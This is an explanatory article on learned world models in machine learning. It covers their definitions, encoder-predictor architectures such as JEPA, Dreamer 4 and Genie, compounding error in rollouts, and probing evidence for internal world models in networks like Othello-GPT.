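# Learned world models and the limits of predicting complex systems

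## Systems, states and learned predictive models

A world model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that has learned to predict how a system changes. It takes in a description of the system's current state, often together with a possible action, and outputs a description of the next state. The system can be a video game, a robot's workbench, a stretch of road or the atmosphere. Engineers use world models to forecast and to test actions in simulation before anyone takes them. How well this works depends partly on the model and partly on the system, because some systems are hard to predict however good the model is.

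The idea of a world model predates machine learning. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions, and uses it to test alternatives before acting. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of various frequencies and trace the height of the tide. The device looks nothing like a tide, but Craik's point was that a model only has to work like its object in the respects that matter at the moment, and that because it is a different thing, it must fail to match the object somewhere. (A web page on the psychology of reasoning, *What are mental models?*, credits the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with a similar proposal in 1896.) The current use of "world model" in machine learning comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who in *World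 Models* trained networks to compress and predict what a video game shows, and a separate, far smaller network to play it. They presented the work as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015.

### State, rule, action and observation

A system is the part of the world someone has chosen to predict. Its state is the set of variables that, together with the transition rule, fix its future or the probabilities of its possible futures. The state of a thrown ball includes at least its position and velocity, since a ball two metres up may be rising or falling. The transition rule describes how one state leads to the next, and an action is an input to this rule from a person, robot or program. An observation is what someone measures, and it usually contains less information than the state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats video frames as a partial, indirect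 view of the world. A single frame of the ball, for example, shows where it is but not how fast it is moving.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes two lines from control theory that hold all of this:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

oₜ = q(sₜ, vₜ)

Here s, a and o are the state, action and observation at step t, f is the transition rule, q is the measurement, and w and v are noise. Without w, the system is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, whereas with w they determine only the probability distribution of the next state.

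Elementary cellular automata are about the smallest systems on which one can check these definitions by hand. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and every cell takes its next value from itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Rule 30, which the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983, is this one:

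| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 30. The rule can also be written as a formula, in which the next value is left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is.

Take the row 00100, with zeros everywhere outside it, and update all cells at once from the old values:

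- Cell 1 has neighbourhood 000, and 0 XOR (0 OR 0) = 0.
- Cell 2 has 001, and 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1.
- Cell 3 has 010, and 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1.
- Cell 4 has 100, and 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1.
- Cell 5 has 000 again, which gives 0.

The new row is 01110. MathWorld's *Rule 30* lists the next two rows as 11001 and 1101111, the second of which extends past the original five cells.

The state of this system is the whole row. The system has no noise and no actions, though one could add actions by letting somebody flip a cell between steps. An observer who sees only the centre cell gets the readings 1, 1, 0. A reading of 1 led to 1 the first time and to 0 the next, so the reading is not a state, and a deterministic system looks random to this observer. When the centre is 1, the bracket in the formula equals 1 whatever the right neighbour holds, so the next value is the opposite of the left neighbour, which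 the observer cannot see. If the left neighbour is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best forecast is 50 per cent for each value. The next reading then reveals what the left neighbour had been. Engineers call the general procedure of estimating a hidden state from successive readings filtering. Zhu describes it in two steps, which are to apply the transition rule to the probabilities of all possible states and then to reweight the states by how well each accounts for the new observation.

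### Learning the rule from records

A world model has to learn a system's rule from data, whereas rule 30 was written down by a person. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it computes. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the records. Training repeatedly changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss.

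For a world model the records say what had happened so far, what action followed, and what came next. In the usual probabilistic version the network assigns a probability to each possible next observation, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that occurred. In Zhu's notation, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

−Σ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

where h is the history of observations and actions and the sum runs over the records. A probability of 0.9 on the actual outcome costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are the expensive ones.

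Many models predict a latent state, the network's compressed description of the situation, instead of raw pixels. Ha and Schmidhuber represented each video frame of one game with 32 numbers, and their model used the current numbers, the action and a running memory to predict probabilities for the next 32. They had it output probabilities because many environments contain real randomness. Zhu warns against confusing the latent state with the environment's true state, because the two need not match one to one.

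### Neighbours of the world model

A hand-written simulator does the same job as a world model, except that its rule is written by programmers rather than learned from data. Ha and Schmidhuber, for example, trained a network to imitate a hand-written racing game using 10,000 recorded runs of an agent steering at random.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It answers the question of what to do, while a world model answers what would happen if one did it. Leaving aside the task the agent has to perform, Zhu splits the joint probability of an action and its result as

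p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ) = π(aₜ | hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

where π is the policy and the factor after it is the world model. The two can be very unequal in size. In the racing agent the policy had 867 parameters, against roughly 4.8 million in the parts that compressed and predicted the picture.

A lookup table stores an answer for every case. A table for one cell of rule 30 needs only eight entries. A table for a whole row needs an entry for every possible row, which is 32 for five cells and over a million for twenty, so tables soon become impractical. A table also has no answer for a case nobody recorded. The racing game generates a new track for every run, so a useful predictor has to apply what it learned to frames that were never in its data.

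Researchers disagree most openly about whether video generators are world models. OpenAI representatives called the company's generator Sora a "world simulator". Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects the label in Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*. He defines a world model as anything capable of "action-conditioned future prediction", and Sora produces the entire video from a text prompt, so it cannot show what would have happened had someone acted differently. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also does not count a model as a world model merely because its future images look plausible. By contrast, *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats predicting the next video scene as the core task and arranges video generators into four generations leading to world models.

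Definitions of a world model differ on more than the role of actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) compares NVIDIA's definition, which includes generating video, with that of Hafner and colleagues, which emphasizes predicting latent states from actions. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes a network's capacity. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by function into renderers, simulators and planners. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources, arguing that no engineered system could reproduce them in full. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that no definition is universally accepted and proposes separate names for models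 that forecast the results of actions and models that generate realistic footage.

The dispute over the term "world model" is partly about wording, but it also concerns what the models can predict. A model that does not take actions as input averages over the actions people took in its training data. If it is trained on film of a fork in the road where half the cars turned left, it gives left a probability of one half. That is a correct forecast of traffic, but it does not help a driver decide where to turn. A video generator can also score well on how real its footage looks while showing events that would not have happened.

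Still, requiring a world model to include actions excludes too much. The weather model GraphCast predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables step by step, although nobody controls the atmosphere. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* classes it as a scientific simulator rather than an "agentic" world model because it does not choose interventions. That difference hardly matters for what can be predicted, since a forecaster who only observes a system faces the same hidden variables and mathematical constraints as one who acts on it. It is therefore more useful to define a world model broadly, as any learned predictor of a system's next state or observation, usually given an action. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) uses a similar definition, which includes passive video predictors if they learn how the state evolves but excludes general video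 generators, which aim to produce plausible content.

### Explicit and implicit world models

Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor is an explicit world model, which is a network trained separately to predict a system's dynamics. Such a model can run forward on its own, with its predictions fed back in as input. An implicit world model is knowledge of a system's states and dynamics inside a network trained for another task, such as choosing actions or predicting text.

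Language models are the main candidates for learned world models. They process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each coded as a number. The training loss is low when the network assigns high probability to the token that comes next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute, for each position in the text, how much weight to give every earlier token and combine the tokens' information accordingly.

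The next-token loss has no explicit term for states or transition rules. But text is full of events and their consequences, and a network that has learned something about glass and stone floors will assign more probability to "shattered" after a sentence about a dropped tumbler. Zhu argues more generally that, depending on the passage, this objective can train a network to predict the result of an action or the action that someone would take. This is a reason to expect implicit world models, but it does not establish that a given network has one. The network might also do well by using word patterns that have little to do with glass, and only tests on the network itself can show which it is doing.

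### Which variables, how far ahead, how precisely

A claim that a system is predictable or unpredictable has to specify which variables are being predicted, how far ahead, and how precisely. Without these details, "Rule 30 is predictable", "the weather is predictable" and "markets are unpredictable" are neither true nor false. One can check a claim such as "the noon temperature in Oslo can be predicted five days ahead to within two degrees".

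How predictable the cellular automaton rule 30 is depends on which variable is being predicted. When the rule starts from a single 1, the left edge of the figure moves out by one cell per step, because the pattern 001 always produces a 1. After a trillion steps, the cell a trillion places to the left will therefore hold a 1. The centre cell is harder to predict. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) describes the direct method, which is to run the rule for all n steps and takes on the order of n² cell updates, and offers a prize for settling whether a real shortcut exists. The share of 1s in the centre column can be predicted approximately. Wolfram counted 7 in the first 10 steps, 52 in the first 100, 481 in the first 1,000 and 500,025,038 in the first billion. At a billion steps, it is safe to forecast that the share will be half, to within a tenth of a percentage point, even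 though nobody could say what the next cell would be without computing it. The claim that the share is exactly half in the long run is much more precise, and Wolfram had no proof of it.

Forecasts further ahead depend on more of the present row. The value of a cell one step ahead depends on three present cells, two steps ahead on five, and n steps ahead on 2n + 1. Forecasting one cell a hundred steps ahead therefore depends on 201 present cells, and not knowing just one of them can make the forecast wrong. Under rule 30, changing the leftmost of the 201 always flips the result, because the rule XORs in the left neighbour's value at every step.

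A network that chooses its own latent state can fail by assigning the same constant to every situation. It then predicts future latent states perfectly at any time horizon, as Zhu points out, but the predictions are useless for any decision. A low error on latent states therefore means little until someone shows which variables of the actual system can be recovered from those states.

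## How explicit world models are built and run forward

Most explicit world models consist of two networks. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state. The predictor takes that latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Its output has the same form as its input state, so one can feed it back in with another action to predict further ahead. Some models also have a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. The main design choice is what the training loss compares, because this determines which facts about a scene end up in the latent state.

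### Encoder, predictor and decoder

LeWorldModel is small enough to describe almost in full. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained it on recordings of simulated tasks, without rewards or task labels. In one of these, Push-T, an agent pushes a block across a flat surface towards a target position. The two networks compute

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

where z is the latent state and the hat marks a forecast. The encoder has about 5 million parameters and reduces each image to 192 numbers. The predictor, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, forecasts the next 192. The loss compares only latent states, so training needs no decoder. Maes and colleagues trained one separately, to see what the 192 numbers contained.

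Because a single image does not show velocity, LeWorldModel's predictor receives several recent latent states at once. The older solution is a recurrent encoder, which Zhu writes as zₜ = φ(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where the new latent state zₜ depends on the previous state zₜ₋₁, the last action aₜ₋₁ and the new image oₜ. A recurrent state can retain information for as long as the network has learned to keep it, whereas a model with a fixed window loses everything older than the window.

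### Reconstructing the observation

Dreamer is a series of agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, that learn to act inside a learned world model. Up to Dreamer 3 this model had a recurrent latent state. Leaving aside the terms for rewards, its loss at each step is in essence

−log p(oₜ | zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ]

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder gives the actual image a high probability. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over the latent state, q, which depends on the new image, and the predictor's, p, which does not. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Lowering it trains the predictor to match the encoder, and also pushes the encoder to leave out details that can't be predicted from the past.

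A constant latent state would have a high reconstruction loss, because no decoder could rebuild different images from it. But the loss weights objects by how much of the picture they cover. A ball three pixels wide in a 100 by 100 image takes up 9 of 10,000 pixels, so the latent state can omit the ball with almost no increase in the loss, even if the whole game depends on it. Background texture also uses up some of the latent state's capacity.

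Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the recurrent design of earlier Dreamer models with a transformer in Dreamer 4. They first trained an encoder and decoder, with 400 million parameters in total, to reconstruct video frames while hiding up to 90 per cent of each image from the encoder. They then froze both and trained the 1.6-billion-parameter transformer to predict the latent states by denoising, a technique from video generation explained below.

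### Predicting the next representation

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, does without reconstruction. Its basic loss is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

which is the squared distance between the forecast latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next image. The encoder thus supplies both the predictor's input and its target. It can therefore bring the loss to zero with the constant latent state mentioned earlier. Researchers call this representation collapse.

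Several methods can prevent collapse. One is to freeze a pretrained encoder and train only the predictor, as DINO-WM does according to *H-JEPA* (2026). A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but it also cannot learn to represent anything its earlier training left out. For models that train the encoder, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists two standard methods. One adds a penalty when the latent numbers vary too little from image to image or duplicate one another. The other computes the targets with a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the encoder's past parameters. The second method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, so it is hard to predict from theory when it will fail.

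LeWorldModel uses a single penalty instead:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z), with λ = 0.1

SIGReg takes a batch Z of latent states, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and penalizes each resulting set of numbers for how far it is from a bell curve. If every image mapped to the same point, the numbers in each set would be identical and the penalty would be large. In Two-Room, a very simple environment where an agent only moves between two rooms, LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier JEPA model. Maes and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty forces the encoder to spread a scene with very few degrees of freedom over all 192 dimensions.

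A JEPA model keeps whatever helps it predict later latent states. V-JEPA, Meta's video version, hides part of a clip and predicts the latent description of the hidden part. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of robot-assisted surgery, explains that this frees the network from reproducing smoke or shiny reflections, which it could not infer anyway, so it can use its capacity to represent how instruments and anatomy are arranged. Tests on LeWorldModel fit this description. On Push-T, a linear readout of the latent state correlated at 0.99 with the block's true position and at 0.90 with its angle. When the researchers made objects jump to random places, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments tested, while a sudden change of colour had no significant effect. The separately trained decoder recovered the overall scene but not fine details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

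A predictable feature may not be useful, however. A clock in the corner of the image is easy to predict but gives a robot no information about the block. Zhu calls a latent state control-sufficient if an agent that uses it can perform as well as one that uses the full history, and the JEPA loss does not guarantee this. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two terms to the loss. One requires that the action can be recovered from two consecutive latent states, and the other ties latent states to the robot's measured configuration and motion. Adding the second term to the first raised success on all four tasks. *OmniRAS* warns that the training loss can fall without the representation improving, so the loss would not have revealed the problem.

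Squared error also works badly when the future is uncertain. If a car at a fork is equally likely to go left or right, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two latent states, which may not correspond to any possible scene. *VJEPA* (2026) replaces the single forecast with a probability distribution, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that so far only theory and toy experiments support this method.

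### Generating video frames

Genie is Google DeepMind's series of models that generate a scene from a prompt and let a user move around in it. Genie 3 produces one frame at a time and takes up to a minute of earlier frames into account, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Hafner and colleagues place it among the controllable video models built on architectures such as diffusion transformers, which learn by removing noise from frames. Training takes a real frame x₁ and a frame of pure noise x₀ and mixes them:

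x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at τ = 1 it is the real frame. In a common version, the network receives the mixture and τ and has to output the direction from noise to frame, with the loss

‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

A world model of this kind also receives the earlier frames and the user's actions. To generate a new frame, the program starts from fresh noise and changes it in small steps along the predicted direction. Typical models need 64 steps or more per frame. Dreamer 4, which applies the same idea to latent states, needs four because Hafner and colleagues also trained it to take large steps.

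Since each run starts from different noise, the car at the fork goes left in some runs and right in others, instead of following an average of the two paths. But the model has to produce everything visible, down to the leaves, and the loss doesn't directly reward keeping an accurate record of things outside the picture. The model can therefore generate footage that looks right but gets the consequences of an action wrong. Hafner and colleagues saw this in Oasis, an earlier model of the video game Minecraft. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built.

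Researchers still disagree about whether a world model should reconstruct images. LeCun objects that reconstruction wastes capacity, and *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study of video models which found that their latent states become informative about actions through prediction rather than reconstruction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what information a latent state has lost. The answer probably depends on the use, since someone who wants to walk around in a simulated scene needs pixels, but a robot that only has to compare outcomes does not.

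### Rollouts and compounding error

A rollout encodes one starting observation and then applies the predictor repeatedly, with a new action at each step. After the first step, the predictor's inputs are its own earlier outputs, including any errors in them, whereas in one-step training its inputs come from real observations.

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the standard bound on how these errors grow. Suppose that the model's error in a single step is never more than e, and that the real system never multiplies the difference between two states by more than L in one step. Call the error after k steps Eₖ. The next step adds a fresh error of at most e, and the system's own dynamics turn the existing error into at most L·Eₖ. Therefore

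Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L·Eₖ

Starting from no error, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After T steps it is

E_T ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply Te when L = 1. For a one-step error of 0.01 this gives:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, the system shrinks old errors, and the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L), here 0.1. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, and a more accurate model helps little. At L = 1.1, halving the one-step error adds only about seven steps before the bound reaches a given size. Li and colleagues consider values above 1 normal for tasks with a lot of physical contact, where a slightly different touch can send an object somewhere else, and for chaotic systems, which a later section covers.

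The bound describes the worst case. Real errors partly cancel and cannot grow beyond the range of the system, so nobody would observe an error of 1,378 in a joint angle. The bound can also be too low, because it assumes that e stays constant. Researchers measure e on recorded states, but errors can push a rollout into states that the records do not cover, where the model may be much less accurate. A low one-step error on test data is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict fifty steps ahead.

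### Training for longer forecasts

One remedy is to make the model less sensitive to small flaws in the frames it has already generated. Dreamer 4 does this by adding a little noise to past frames when it generates video. Its developers also found that having the network predict the direction towards the clean latent state left subtle errors that accumulated from frame to frame, so they had it predict the state itself. Also computing the loss on clean latent states cut the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated videos differ statistically from real ones, from 326 to 151.

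Multi-step training runs the model forward for K steps and applies the loss to the end of the rollout. One-step training weights every transition equally, although in a system with L above 1 an early error does more damage than a late one. A loss on the endpoint instead weights each step by its effect on the final result. However, training must then trace each parameter's effect back through K applications of the network, which takes more memory and becomes unstable as K grows.

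In direct prediction, the network takes the current observation and the whole sequence of actions and outputs the state K steps later in one pass, without a step-by-step rollout. No errors feed back into the input, but the function is harder to learn, just as a cell in the cellular automaton rule 30 depends on more of the current row the further ahead it is predicted.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated walking humanoid. They took an existing recurrent model whose developers had trained it to predict at most three steps ahead, retrained it for up to 100, and set both versions against their own direct predictor. The table gives the mean squared error of the final state, on a scale where the variables are normalised:

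| Steps ahead | Recurrent, trained to 3 steps | Recurrent, trained to 100 steps | Direct, trained to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

If normalising gives each variable a variance of one, as it usually does, then always guessing the average would score about 1. By that standard, the short-trained model's predictions at 200 steps were barely better than guessing the average. Most of the improvement came from the training objective, since the retrained recurrent model nearly matched the direct one. However, both long-trained models were worse than the short-trained one at predicting a single step.

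The gains were also much smaller when the humanoid moved at random throughout, which it had done only in short stretches in the training data. At 100 steps, retraining reduced the error only from 0.80 to 0.63, and direct prediction reduced it to 0.61. In another test, a direct predictor trained on up to 50 steps became much less accurate beyond that range. Direct prediction also forecasts each step separately, so its forecasts for steps 40 and 41 can be inconsistent with each other. The environments were deterministic simulations, and Li and colleagues did not test whether better forecasts led to better control.

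A third approach is to forecast the distant future in fewer, longer steps. *H-JEPA* does this by stacking several JEPA models, each working on a longer timescale than the one below.

### What current systems can do

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained an action-conditioned predictor on a small amount of robot data. According to *RoboJEPA* (October 2026), the resulting model could move a Franka robot arm towards a goal given as an image, without training on the particular task. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds, which is still slow for a robot, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that had to generate pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* takes this comparison from the developers' paper. The successor, V-JEPA 2.1, applies the loss to each image patch and at several depths of the encoder. *RoboJEPA* keeps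 the V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains predictors of increasing size on large datasets from several types of robot.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Maes and colleagues report that it planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beat DINO-WM on two of four tasks, came slightly behind on a third, and lost clearly only on Two-Room. They acknowledge that it can plan only over short horizons. The closest to an independent test is a comparison by Liu and colleagues, but it is not neutral either, because they were testing their own competing model. Their model reached 100 per cent success on Two-Room, 98 on Push-T and 87 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. It beat LeWorldModel on all three and did about equally well on the fourth task.

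Such percentage comparisons are less reliable than they look. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, found that at least five recent papers each used a separate implementation of the same planning algorithm, and small differences between implementations can change the results. They also point out that most benchmarks test models under conditions close to those of training. A model can succeed there by exploiting correlations in the data without learning the dynamics. Their software lets researchers vary colours, shapes, masses and friction to test for this, though several of its developers also built LeWorldModel.

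The most detailed results for complicated interactions come from Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues trained this world model on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, then had an agent practise entirely inside it. In the real game, the agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of one-hour episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The developers describe the agent as the first to get diamonds by learning from recordings alone.

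A person also played inside the world model, which tests its predictions more directly. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. The model ran at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, but its context window covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. A revised edition of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the progress over earlier Dreamers to a more powerful world model and more varied data, and says the drawback is slower generation.

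Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings of actions. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video included the player's keyboard and mouse input, on one measure of image accuracy the model kept 85 per cent of the benefit of having that input for every hour, and on another it kept all of the benefit. This is useful because the internet is full of video with no record of the actions behind it.

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and lets users change a running scene by typing. Only a small group of testers had access at launch. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. This seems inconsistent with Google's announcement of Genie 3, quoted in The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text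 prompts* (2025), which promised "a few minutes" at 24 frames per second. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details can still drift in longer simulations. It also describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

Google says that Genie 4 simulates collisions and aerodynamics accurately, but a claim of visual consistency does not establish this. One minute at Genie 3's frame rate is 1,440 rollout steps. Over that many steps, a model can drift from what would really have happened to a scene that looks just as convincing, and a viewer with nothing to compare it to would not notice.

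## Evidence for world models inside trained networks

A network trained only to continue sequences, such as a language model, has no separate predictor that researchers can run forward and check. To find out whether it contains an implicit world model or relies on statistical patterns in its training data, they have to examine its internals or test it on unfamiliar tasks. Most use games and other small systems, where they know the true state at every step.

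### Probes, interventions and new tasks

As a network processes a sequence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. An accurate probe shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe can also compute part of the answer itself, for example by working out the board from activations that only record the moves. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

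An intervention tests whether the network uses the state it encodes. The researcher changes the activations so that they encode a different state, then lets the network finish its computation. If the output fits the altered state, the prediction depends on those activations. This result holds only for the predictions tested, and the network may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

A transfer test trains the network briefly on a new task that depends on the same state. If the network's knowledge is organised around the state, it should need few examples, because what it learns about one route to a state applies to all the others. Failure is harder to interpret, because the brief training may be at fault or the network may represent the system with different variables from the ones the researcher had in mind.

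### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and these change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction on new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

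At best, a probe with a hidden layer misread 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misread at least 20 per cent. For each of 1,000 positions, the researchers then altered one square in the network's internal board and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Memorised games are unlikely to explain the result on unreachable boards, since no game contains them.

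Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Working out the colour from this requires an XOR with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a linear probe for colours. A probe can therefore fail because it is trained to predict the state in a different form from the one the network uses. The researchers could also flip a disc in the internal board by adding a vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position.

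Othello-GPT's internal board does not explain all of its behavior. From about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But interventions on the internal board still worked in endgames, so the network probably uses several methods at once.

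Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments by training seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They report that the models' internal features resembled one another and matched the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without labelled boards to guide the matching.

### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but in many systems the observations leave the state uncertain, so a good forecaster needs the filtering described in the first section. The probabilities it assigns to the possible states form a belief state, which is required for optimal prediction according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

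*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024) tested whether transformers learn belief states. One of the training systems, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each sequence of observations leads to a particular point, and for Mess3 these points form a fractal. The researchers calculated the fractal from the system's definition, then found a linear projection of the trained network's activations onto a plane that closely reproduced it.

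This probing result shows that the information is present but doesn't establish how the network uses it. It suggests that an implicit world model can include uncertainty about the state. The ideal update processes observations one at a time, whereas a transformer combines information from all earlier positions through attention. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* shows that, as a result, the beliefs the network computes differ from the ideal ones.

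### Street maps and the trouble with next-step accuracy

A program can make almost perfect predictions without tracking the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 played on a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. The state is the number of discs in each column. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. A network has recovered the rules if it predicts the legal next steps exactly after every possible sequence, but it can be right nearly all the time without coming close to recovering them.

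The researchers therefore measured two properties using longer continuations. Sequence compression is the extent to which a network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Sequence distinction is the extent to which it finds the continuations possible from one state but impossible from another.

Vafa and colleagues applied both measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100 per cent of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But they did badly on the new measures. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. These errors caused route-finding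 to break down when the researchers forced detours.

### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to generalise when the data leave several possibilities open. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used it to build a transfer test, which they call an inductive bias probe. For a system with a finite number of states, it works as follows:

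1. Assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Label 100 sequences according to the state in which they end.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on these examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
5. Start again from the original network with new random labels, for 100 rounds in all.

Since the labels are random, the probe does not count how many predictions are correct. It checks whether the network treats sequences alike when they end in the same state. The two scores are

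R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

where P is the average over pairs of sequences and over rounds. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. The reported values are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero.

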